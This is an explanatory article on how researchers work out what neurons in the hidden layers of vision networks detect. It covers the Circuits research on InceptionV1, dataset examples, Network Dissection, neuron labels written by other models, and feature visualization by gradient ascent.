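# What the hidden layers of vision networks detect, and how researchers find out

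## Hidden layers, neurons and the aims of the research programme

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "Labrador retriever" or "streetcar". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure tunes the weights on labelled photographs. The hidden layers are the steps between the pixels and the label. In them the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and no engineer decides what these numbers should stand for.

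From 2017 to 2021, a group of researchers around Chris Olah, first at Google and later at OpenAI, tried to work out what the neurons in the hidden layers of vision networks stand for. They published most of their results in Distill, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning. They took nearly all their examples from one network, InceptionV1, which they studied piece by piece.

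### What a convolutional network computes

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. The first hidden layer passes a set of filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the number lying under it, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. For filter *k* at position (*x*, *y*) the result is

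$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\ b_k+\sum_{i,j,c} w_k(i,j,c)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where *h_c* is channel *c* of the layer below (at the very bottom, one of the three colours), *w_k* holds the weights of the filter and *b_k* is its constant. The cut at zero goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It looks like a trifle, but without it a stack of such layers would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum, and the extra depth would gain nothing.

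A channel consists of the results of one filter at every position. Because the filter's weights are the same at every position, a channel that responds to a curve in the top left of a picture also responds to that curve in the bottom right. The next layer takes these channels as input, just as the first layer took the colours. In InceptionV1, for instance, a filter in the third hidden layer covers 3 × 3 positions in each of 64 channels, so it has 576 weights.

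A pooling step, which has no weights, comes between some of the layers. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and discards the rest. InceptionV1 does this over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods at every second position, which halves the grid's width and height. Some information about exact position is lost, and each later filter covers more of the picture.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the picture that can affect it, and the size of the field follows from the filters. If neighbouring positions in a layer lie *s* pixels apart in the original picture, a filter *k* positions wide adds (*k* − 1) × *s* pixels to the field's width. The first filters of InceptionV1 are 7 pixels wide and move in steps of 2. Pooling over 3 positions widens the field to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels and doubles the step to 4, and the 3 × 3 filters that follow widen it to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. A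 neuron at that depth cannot respond to a whole dog in close-up, whatever its weights, because most of the dog lies outside its field.

The activations of a layer form a three-dimensional block. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents it as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell is a single neuron. A slice at one depth is a channel, a map of where in the image one detector fired. A column at one position contains the strength of every detector's response there. Writers in this field often say "neuron" when they mean the whole channel, because the network applies the same weights at every position. This is harmless as long as readers remember that such a "neuron" has hundreds of values for each image.

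### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network under the name GoogLeNet. The network won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, which used a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classes, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are hard even for people to tell apart. About a hundred of the classes are kinds of dog, which partly explains why dogs appear so often below.

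The design's distinctive feature is a module that runs filters of several sizes in parallel. Each module has branches with 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and one with pooling, and it stacks their outputs into one block. In the first module, the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, in that order, for a total of 256. Large filters over hundreds of channels take a lot of computation, so the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 branches begin with a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels.

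The table lists the hidden layers by their names in the Distill articles, with the grid sizes and channel counts that Szegedy and colleagues published. The values in the last column were calculated with the rule above, using the widest branch at each step.

| Layer | Positions | Channels | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
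| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 587 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

The input picture is 224 pixels wide, so in mixed4b and later layers, a neuron near the centre can in principle respond to any part of it. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions. A last layer of weights turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 scores called logits, one for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

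For each photograph, the training procedure computes how a small change in each weight would alter the probability the network gives to the correct label, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises it. Szegedy and colleagues also attached extra classifiers to middle layers during training to strengthen the training signal there. These were also trained only on the labels, so no part of the training specifies that the layer mixed3b should detect curves or that mixed4c should detect wheels.

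Researchers want to know what the channels in the hidden layers respond to, at what depth each kind of response appears, and how to find out. Szegedy and colleagues expected higher layers to capture more abstract features and chose the mix of filter sizes accordingly. They assumed this when designing the network, and warned that its success might have little to do with the principles behind the design. The raw activations are also hard to interpret, because for one picture the layer mixed4c alone produces 14 × 14 × 512, or about 100,000, numbers without units.

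*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", although the paper's authors did not yet know why. Results from a network chosen for being easy to interpret are better evidence about that network than about networks in general.

### From the cat's cortex to Distill

The idea of studying a single unit by finding what activates it comes from physiology. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel lowered microelectrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, projected simple patterns onto a screen and recorded from one cell at a time. They found cells that fired for a bar or an edge at one angle, in one part of the visual field, and stopped firing as the angle changed. Researchers can study an artificial network in the same way, and they can also record from every unit at once and examine every connection.

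Researchers can also run the experiment backwards and compute an image that activates a chosen unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) credits the core idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. The method became famous by accident in 2015. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka wrote in *Inceptionism* (2015) that people understand "surprisingly little" of why some models work and others do not, and their attempts to look inside the models produced hallucinatory landscapes. Two weeks later they released a code example, *DeepDream* (2015), and a small art movement grew out of it.

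DeepDream amplifies whatever a layer as a whole already responds to, so its pictures are striking but support only vague conclusions. In the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors made pictures for individual channels throughout GoogLeNet, and reported detectors for things like buttons, patches of cloth and buildings in its middle layers. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote on Google's research blog that these pictures did not show how the neurons affect the network's final output. The Distill article they were announcing, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined the pictures with estimates of influence, so that a reader could see how a floppy-ear detector raised the probability of "Labrador retriever". They also released Lucid, a software library for making such pictures, and notebooks that ran the code in a web browser. These let outsiders repeat the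 experiments or try them on channels that the articles had not shown.

By 2019 researchers had shifted their attention from single neurons to combinations of neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps the joint activations that a million photographs produce in a layer. It compares neurons to the 26 letters, since knowing the alphabet gives little idea of what English can express. The Circuits thread, which began in March 2020, returned to small parts of networks and the weights between them. It was a series of short articles with room for comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Microscope, a public website, followed a month later. OpenAI described it as covering every significant layer and neuron of eight vision networks. InfoQ (2020) reported that the site shows synthesised pictures for each unit, the photographs that excite the unit most, and plots of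 the unit's response to families of artificial images.

In July 2021, the journal Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. Its volunteer editors were burnt out, having spent more than 50 hours each on some early submissions, and had come to doubt that such articles needed a journal. They also acknowledged the criticism that Distill published too many pieces by its own editors. They replied that an arm's-length colleague made the decision in those cases and that each piece had taken immense effort, and the journal made its reviews of published work public. Still, much of the evidence comes from one small group of collaborators, so tests by outsiders are more valuable than usual.

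The research had begun to move on to other kinds of network before the journal Distill went on hiatus. In March 2021 OpenAI presented a study of neurons in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, and Distill published the full article. After the hiatus began, the work continued elsewhere, mostly on language models.

### Three speculative claims

The Circuits thread opened with a kind of manifesto. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, worded as follows:

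1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions."
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues added to their first two claims that features and circuits can be "rigorously studied and understood". They called all three claims speculative, and meant them both as statements of fact and as advice about how to do the work. They modelled them on the three claims with which Theodor Schwann summed up the new cell theory in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues cite it to show that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it fails.

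A direction, in the first claim, is a weighted combination of the channels in a layer. If the activations at some position are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, a direction assigns them fixed weights *v*₁, *v*₂, …, and the feature has the value *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … A single neuron is the case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Olah and colleagues mostly discuss single neurons, and say that after thousands of hours of studying them, they believe the typical neuron is understandable. They bring in directions because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, perhaps because the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and the claim that features are directions does not specify which ones to look at. *Feature Visualization* had already reported having "almost no clue" how to choose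 them.

A circuit is a part of the network small enough to follow. It consists of a few features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights that connect them. The second claim depends on the first, because a reader can interpret the weight between two channels only if they understand both channels. If each channel has five unrelated meanings, that one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and there is no obvious way to separate them.

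Olah and colleagues are most cautious about the third claim, universality, which could be false even if the first two are true. They call their evidence for it anecdotal, since they had found only a couple of simple features in several networks. They compare this to biology. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and would study only the few species they cared about most. Likewise, if features differ from network to network, researchers who spend months on InceptionV1 learn only about InceptionV1. They would do better to study a handful of networks that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

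### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability had no agreed way to judge research. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described young sciences as lacking a shared view of their objects, methods and standards, and they found the likeness to their own field eerie. Neighbouring disciplines offered two possible standards. Machine-learning researchers tend to want a benchmark, a fixed test that gives each method a score. Researchers in human-computer interaction tend to want user studies, in which volunteers work with an explanation and the experimenter measures whether it helped them.

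The objection to both is that they measure whether a method is useful, not whether it describes the network accurately. An explanation can raise people's confidence, or even their accuracy at some task, and still misdescribe what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues therefore propose studying a trained network as a biologist studies an organism, by making a definite claim about it and then looking for an observation that would refute it.

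Falsifiable claims are easier to make about small parts of a network than about the whole, which is too complicated for anyone to say much about it that is both precise and reliably true. For example, if a certain channel in mixed3b detects curves of a certain orientation, photographs that excite it strongly should contain such curves, and drawn curves should excite it less and less as they rotate away from the preferred angle. Someone who understands how the weights connect earlier channels to this one should also be able to predict the effect of editing those weights. For a small enough circuit, the prediction can be calculated.

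This is a good argument for studying small parts, but it leaves two questions open. The first is whether the description of a part is complete. Curve detectors are the most closely studied family in the network, yet Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare stimulus of another kind also activates them, and they noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. A channel can still be said to respond to curves despite such exceptions, but someone who wants to rely on the network would need to know that it responds to nothing else, which is much harder to establish.

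Another difficulty is getting from an understanding of the parts to an understanding of the whole network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that statements about circuits are far narrower than statements about behaviour, but hoped that "with sufficient effort" the broad statements could be broken down into narrow ones. Even if each part of a network were intelligible, the whole might not be, because there are so many parts and the small leftover weights have an effect when added together.

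They were less troubled by the charge that looking at pictures of neurons is too qualitative to be science. They compared it to the discovery of cells, which was also a qualitative result. By their account, the microscope languished for some fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Hooke's readers could trust that his lens magnified something real, whereas researchers have to show that a picture synthesised by a computer to excite a neuron also reveals something real. Even when an ordinary photograph makes a neuron fire, it is unclear which of the many things in the photograph caused the response.

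## Evidence from photographs that excite a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at the photographs that activate it most. The researcher runs a collection of photographs through the network, records the neuron's activation for each one, and sorts the photographs by activation. For a whole channel, the researcher sorts by a single number per photograph, usually the largest or the mean of the values at all positions. The researcher then crops the highest-ranked photographs to the region around the strongest response and looks for what the crops have in common. Researchers call photographs chosen this way "dataset examples."

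The photographs that differ most from the rest can be the most informative. The examples for unit 143 of mixed4a in *Feature Visualization* include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. A dog detector would not be expected to respond to a spoon, so this photograph suggests that the unit detects fur texture rather than dogs.

### Beyond the top of the ranking

Most methods use only the images that excite a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They took ResNet-50, a later and deeper classifier than InceptionV1, set each channel to zero in turn, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. On average, the 15 images that excited a channel most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and the top 100 for about 1.5%. The top 15 make up only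 0.03% of the set, so they matter more per image than the rest. But the top tenth of the images account for only 31% of the effect, and the top half for 77%.

A neuron can respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the top 15 photographs would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dog-like animals. It is better to draw examples from several activation ranges, including near zero. The lowest range is useful because it can show what the neuron fails to detect. If a supposed snow detector stays near zero for half of all snow scenes, it needs a different description.

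### Finding the part that matters

Even a crop around a strong response may contain several things. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a way to trace a response back to the pixels. They used it on an eight-layer network that they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The network was much like AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

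Zeiler and Fergus's procedure runs the network backwards from a single activation. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, then undo the steps below it one by one. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so they recorded the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood during the forward pass. On the way back, they put the signal in that position, set negative values to zero and applied the layer's filters in flipped form. They repeated these steps until they reached the pixels. The result is a faint fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

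They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the projections all highlighted grass in the background, so naming the channel after the objects in the foreground would have been wrong.

The recorded pooling positions come from the photograph, so some of the likeness between a projection and its photograph is built in. As a separate check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and watched the channel's activity, which fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. In one photograph, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to people's faces, while the network's label depended on the dog, so knowing what the most active channel detects may not explain the label.

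### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked people to name what units respond to. They compared two AlexNet networks, one trained to classify the objects in ImageNet and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom and art gallery. The scene network was trained without object labels.

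"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" measured which region of an image affects each unit in a network trained to recognize scenes. For each unit, it took the images that excited the unit most from a set of 200,000, covered a patch 11 pixels wide at each of about 5,000 positions, and recorded how the activation changed. Averaging the resulting maps gave the region that affects the unit in practice. In the last pooling layer this region was about 72 pixels wide, whereas the filter sizes imply 195. Receptive fields calculated from filter sizes are therefore upper limits, and in the later layers they are much larger than the regions that affect the units.

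Zhou and colleagues then took the top 60 images for each unit, cut them down to the regions the unit responded to, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, an object or something else. To catch careless workers, the researchers added three images that did not belong. A unit's precision is the share of its 60 images that fitted the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

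In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit tuned to a particular type of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated with how common the object is in scenes (0.54), and more strongly with how often it is the most useful clue to the type of scene (0.84). This suggests that training produces detectors for whatever helps with the task, whether or not the training labels include it.

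### Network Dissection

Asking people what every unit detects is slow and expensive, and networks soon had thousands of units in a layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the naming of units in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged several existing collections of labelled images into Broden, a dataset that covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, people had marked exactly which pixels belong to them.

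The method treats each unit as an attempt to outline a concept. It first runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold. If *M* is this region in an image and *L* is the region that people marked as the concept, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

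$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum |M\cap L|}{\sum |M\cup L|}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the two regions coincide. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and label it with the concept that gave that score. They found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) updated the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using 1,825 concepts and a threshold that keeps the top 1% of positions. In VGG-16, another classifier, trained on scenes, they found an airplane detector, unit 150, with an IoU of 9.0%. Suppose that airplanes also cover 1% of the pixels. In every million pixels, the unit's region and the airplanes would then cover 10,000 each. If they share 1,650 pixels, the union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 1,650 = 18,350, and the IoU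 is 1,650 / 18,350, or about 0.09. About one in six of the pixels where the unit fires strongly would then belong to an airplane. At the cut-off of 0.04, it would be about one in thirteen.

Some of the shortfall is probably because a late layer's grid is too coarse to follow the outline of a wing. Bau and colleagues also tested unit 150 on ImageNet. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated images of airplanes from all other images with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two groups.

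If the unit is right 85.6% of the time on each group, it still responds to about one in seven photographs without an airplane. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so in a collection with equal classes the false alarms would outnumber the airplanes found by more than 80 to 1. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued more generally that precision among the top 60 images does not measure how many lamps fail to excite a lamp unit, or how many other things excite it further down the ranking. They ran AlexNet on over 700,000 photographs that it classified correctly, and found that even the most selective units missed many members of their class, raised many false alarms, or both. Units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work with Network Dissection had called object detectors did no better. This is a sound objection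 to the word "detector", but a unit for fur or wheels would also fail a test based on whole objects and might still have a clear meaning.

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of several networks:

| Network | Training images | Object detectors | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 49 | 21 |
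| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet (objects) | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 774 | 84 |

AlexNet has 256 units in this layer and ResNet has about 2,000, which explains much of the difference in the totals. Both networks had detectors for more distinct objects when trained on scenes. The most common detectors in the networks trained on ImageNet were for dogs.

In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained VGG-16, Bau and colleagues matched units to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The scoring rule may hold down the number of colours. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. A unit whose region covers 0.5% of the pixels can therefore score at most about 0.055 for such a colour, even if it fires on no other colour.

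To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted patches per unit and asked whether the label described most of them. They tested only units whose meaning people had been able to agree on, which were 194 of the 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in that layer and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the same 194 units by kind: 114 responded to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes, 16 to parts, 12 to colours and 8 to materials. Raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for the texture units, compared with 96% of the human labels.

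### When the right label is not on the list

Bau and colleagues had warned that a unit would score poorly if it matched a concept missing from Broden. Olah's group sorted the units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 by hand and found a worse problem, which is that Network Dissection can give a unit the wrong label. Several units in mixed3b looked to them like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection had matched these weakly to whole objects, which such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For example, it had labelled unit 372 a cat detector, but to Olah's group the unit appeared to respond to whiskers oriented to the left.

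A neuron that detects whiskers pointing in a particular direction could be labeled "cat" because whiskers in photographs are mostly on cats, inside the region that people marked as cat. When Bau and colleagues built Broden, they also merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top", so no label could have described the direction of the whiskers.

### Labels written by other models

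Later methods, traced in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), loosen or drop the fixed list of concepts. MILAN (2022) trains a captioning network on descriptions written by people, then uses it to describe neurons in free text. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, to match the images that most excite a neuron to a large vocabulary. Both methods rely on these top-ranked images. According to Oikarinen and Weng, MILAN uses 15 and CLIP-Dissect uses 100.

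MAIA (2024) uses an agent to work out what a neuron detects. The agent is a language model that can also take in images and call on other programs. It can select, generate and edit images, so it can test a guess as well as make one. OpenMAIA followed in 2025. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that these agents are themselves huge and hard to interpret. Describe-and-Dissect, also from 2025, uses one model to caption the image crops that most excite a neuron and another to condense the captions into a label.

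LINE uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly excite the neuron and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the list and its scores to propose a new candidate concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's mean activation on them becomes the candidate's score. After ten rounds, the language model also tries to generalise from the three best candidates. For one neuron first labelled "pool table", LINE found "weightlifting", which excited it more.

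How well these labels score depends on the test. The CoSy benchmark generates pictures from each label and calculates the probability that one of them excites the neuron more than a control image does, so 0.5 is chance. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97, CLIP-Dissect 0.87 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.85. But LINE selects its labels by how strongly generated pictures excite the neuron, which is close to what CoSy measures. Zaigrajew and colleagues also had another model rate how well images fit each label, and measured how strongly the neuron's activation correlated with those ratings. The average correlation was below 0.1 for every method on every network. So a label can name something that strongly excites a neuron but predict little about the neuron's response to most images.

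Oikarinen and Weng tested neuron labels by having a model given only the label predict the neuron's activation on new images, then comparing the predictions with the true values. Labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect did poorly. Oikarinen and Weng instead explain each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One such sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They also replaced the real activations with predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked. On this test, the weighted sums scored more than three times as high as the older labels.

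### Causes and companions

Even with better labels, photographs have a basic weakness as evidence, because things often occur together in the world, such as skis and snow or whiskers and cats. A neuron may respond to only one of the pair, but both descriptions will fit the photographs that excite it most. Removing the neuron from the network can show that it affects the output, but not which description is right.

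Changing the picture is more informative. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of it with a grey square, and Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image generator to remove the labelled object and measure how far the activation falls. Such edits help only if they separate the features that might excite the neuron, and removing a whole airplane also removes its colour and shape. Zhou and colleagues found that unit 759, one of the two units that best matched airplanes in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. If most of the large white ellipsoids in a collection of photographs are aircraft, "airplane" will score well as a label even for a unit that responds only to the shape and colour.

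## Evidence from images synthesised to excite a neuron

Synthesising an image can help to separate features that occur together in photographs. The researcher starts from random noise and changes it gradually to raise a chosen neuron's activation. A tail fin will appear only if it raises the activation, however often tail fins accompany white fuselages in photographs.

The method needs a function *f* of the image *I*, called the objective, which measures the response of interest. In the simplest case *f*(*I*) is the activation of one neuron. The steps are:

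1. Fill *I* with faint random noise.
2. Run the network on *I* and compute *f*(*I*).
3. Compute the gradient ∇*f*(*I*). For every colour value of every pixel, it gives the rate at which *f* would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move the image a small distance along the gradient, with a step size η:

$$I \leftarrow I+\eta\,\nabla f(I)$$

5. Go back to step 2. For the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors repeated the loop 2,560 times.

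Step 3 computes gradients by backpropagation, as in training, but uses them to change the picture instead of the weights.

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the total before the cut at zero is a weighted sum of pixel values. The gradient is therefore the filter's own weights, and every step adds a faint copy of the filter to the image. In deeper layers, the procedure has to recompute the gradient at every step. The gradient there depends on the current image, because the image determines which units are above zero and which positions max pooling selects.

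When a neuron's total is below zero, small changes to the image leave its activation at exactly zero. The gradient is therefore also zero and doesn't show how to change the image. The tutorial for the library Lucid avoids this problem by maximising the total before negative values are set to zero.

### Choosing what to maximise

Researchers use different objectives to answer different questions about the network. In the table, *a_k*(*x*, *y*) is the value of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*), and *s_c* is the logit, or raw score, of class *c*.

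| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_k(x,y)$ | What excites one detector at one position |
| Channel | $\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)$ | What excites the detector across the whole image |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{k,x,y}a_k(x,y)^2$ | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | $s_c$ | What the network counts as evidence for the class |
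| Class probability | $e^{s_c}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ | What makes the class likelier than its rivals |

A channel objective rewards the channel's response at every position, so the picture fills with copies of one pattern. Olah and his co-authors used it for most of their pictures. In an early layer such as mixed3a, it produces a tiling of small textures. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that from mixed4c onwards, where the patterns are larger and more complex, a single-neuron objective often gives a clearer picture.

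The squares in the DeepDream objective explain its runaway effect. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a*∇*a*, so each step strengthens every response in proportion to its current strength. If part of a cloud faintly resembles a dog's face, one step makes the resemblance slightly stronger, and the next step then strengthens it more. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting image.

For a class, maximising the probability seems the obvious choice, but maximising the logit gives better-looking pictures. The gradient of the log-probability suggests a reason:

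$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla s_c-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla s_j$$

The second term rewards removing evidence for other classes, so the probability of "Labrador retriever" can rise without the picture looking any more like a Labrador. Olah and his co-authors call this the standard explanation, but suggest as an alternative that the softmax function may simply be harder to optimise through.

An image can also be synthesised to excite a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's channels. One Lucid notebook draws 528 random weights, one for each channel of mixed4d, and synthesises an image for the resulting direction. The method works equally well for any direction, so it can illustrate a proposed feature but cannot identify which directions matter.

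### Why the plain procedure gives noise

Without further measures, the procedure raises the activation but fills the image with high-frequency noise, which is speckle and fine stripes whose values jump sharply from one pixel to the next. After many steps, traces of what the neuron detects in photographs usually appear, though the noise still dominates. The noise patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

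Part of the cause is how the gradient travels back through layers whose filters move in steps larger than one. In InceptionV1, the first filters cover 7 pixels and move in steps of 2, so the pixels along a row alternate between falling under four filter positions and three. In two dimensions, a pixel can therefore fall under 16, 12 or 9 positions. The gradient at a pixel under 16 positions sums more terms than at a neighbour under 9, which produces a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the picture's content.

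Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it sends all of the gradient in each neighbourhood to the position of the largest value. InceptionV1 halves its grid four times between the pixels and mixed4a, through one strided convolution and three pooling steps, and each adds its own unevenness. Olah and his co-authors thought this was an important part of the explanation for the noise, but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

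### Penalties, random shifts and learned priors

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies directly. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi introduced a penalty on total variation in 2015. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the procedure then maximises

$$f(I)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(I)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other researchers blurred the image at every step, which amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods also suppress real edges, since an edge is a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its strong edges, reduces this damage a little.

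A second remedy is to change the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the changes can build up. The objective becomes an average over random transformations τ:

$$\max_I\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(I))\big]$$

To make its pictures, *Feature Visualization* padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Moving the image by one pixel misaligns a checkerboard that exploits the filters' two-pixel step, but leaves a picture of an eye recognisable.

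The Lucid tutorial prints the final value of the objective for one channel, unit 476 of mixed4a. Without transformations, the objective reached 2,420. It reached 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with shifts, scaling by up to 20% and rotation by up to 10 degrees. These are single runs, but the differences are large. Together, the random changes roughly halved the activation, so a higher activation does not mean a more informative picture.

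The third remedy is a learned prior, which is a model of what real images look like. One version trains a generator *G* to turn a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic picture, then searches for the *z* that maximises *f*(*G*(*z*)). This gives the most photorealistic results because the search is limited to pictures the generator can make, but a viewer can no longer tell which details excite the neuron and which come from the generator. If a neuron responds to fur, a generator that has mostly learned to draw whole animals may add a face.

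*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to photographs. Unconstrained optimisation produces images whose content comes entirely from the network under study, but they may be unintelligible. Photographs are realistic but include all the accidental correlations found in the world. Each constraint added to the optimisation moves the method closer to the photograph end of the scale.

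Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this trade-off as an optimisation problem. Let *p* be the distribution of natural images and *s*(*I*) the activation of a feature. They look for the distribution *q* that stays as close as possible to *p* while its images reach a required average activation. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

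$$q_\beta(I)=\frac{p(I)\,e^{\beta s(I)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and as β grows the weight shifts towards images that excite the feature strongly. Keeping only the photographs above some activation threshold gives a different distribution. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, the thresholded distribution is never closer to natural images than *q_β*.

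To draw images from *q_β*, they use the activations of features from the vision network DINOv3 to steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. Steering with activations instead of a text prompt avoids losing detail in a translation into words. But the diffusion model stands in for *p*, so the old objection to learned priors still applies to whatever it adds.

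### Searching in a different basis

The most effective technique in *Feature Visualization* changes how the program stores the image. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform converts pixel values into the strengths and positions of these waves. The program stores the image as wave coefficients *z*, multiplies them by fixed scales *w* that are larger for low frequencies, and converts the result to pixels:

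$$I=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

The program then takes gradient steps in *z*. In natural images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and most of the energy lies in low frequencies. With suitable scales, the frequency coefficients are uncorrelated and all have about the same energy. The three colour channels are also correlated, so the program measures their correlation in the training images and uses new colour axes that remove it.

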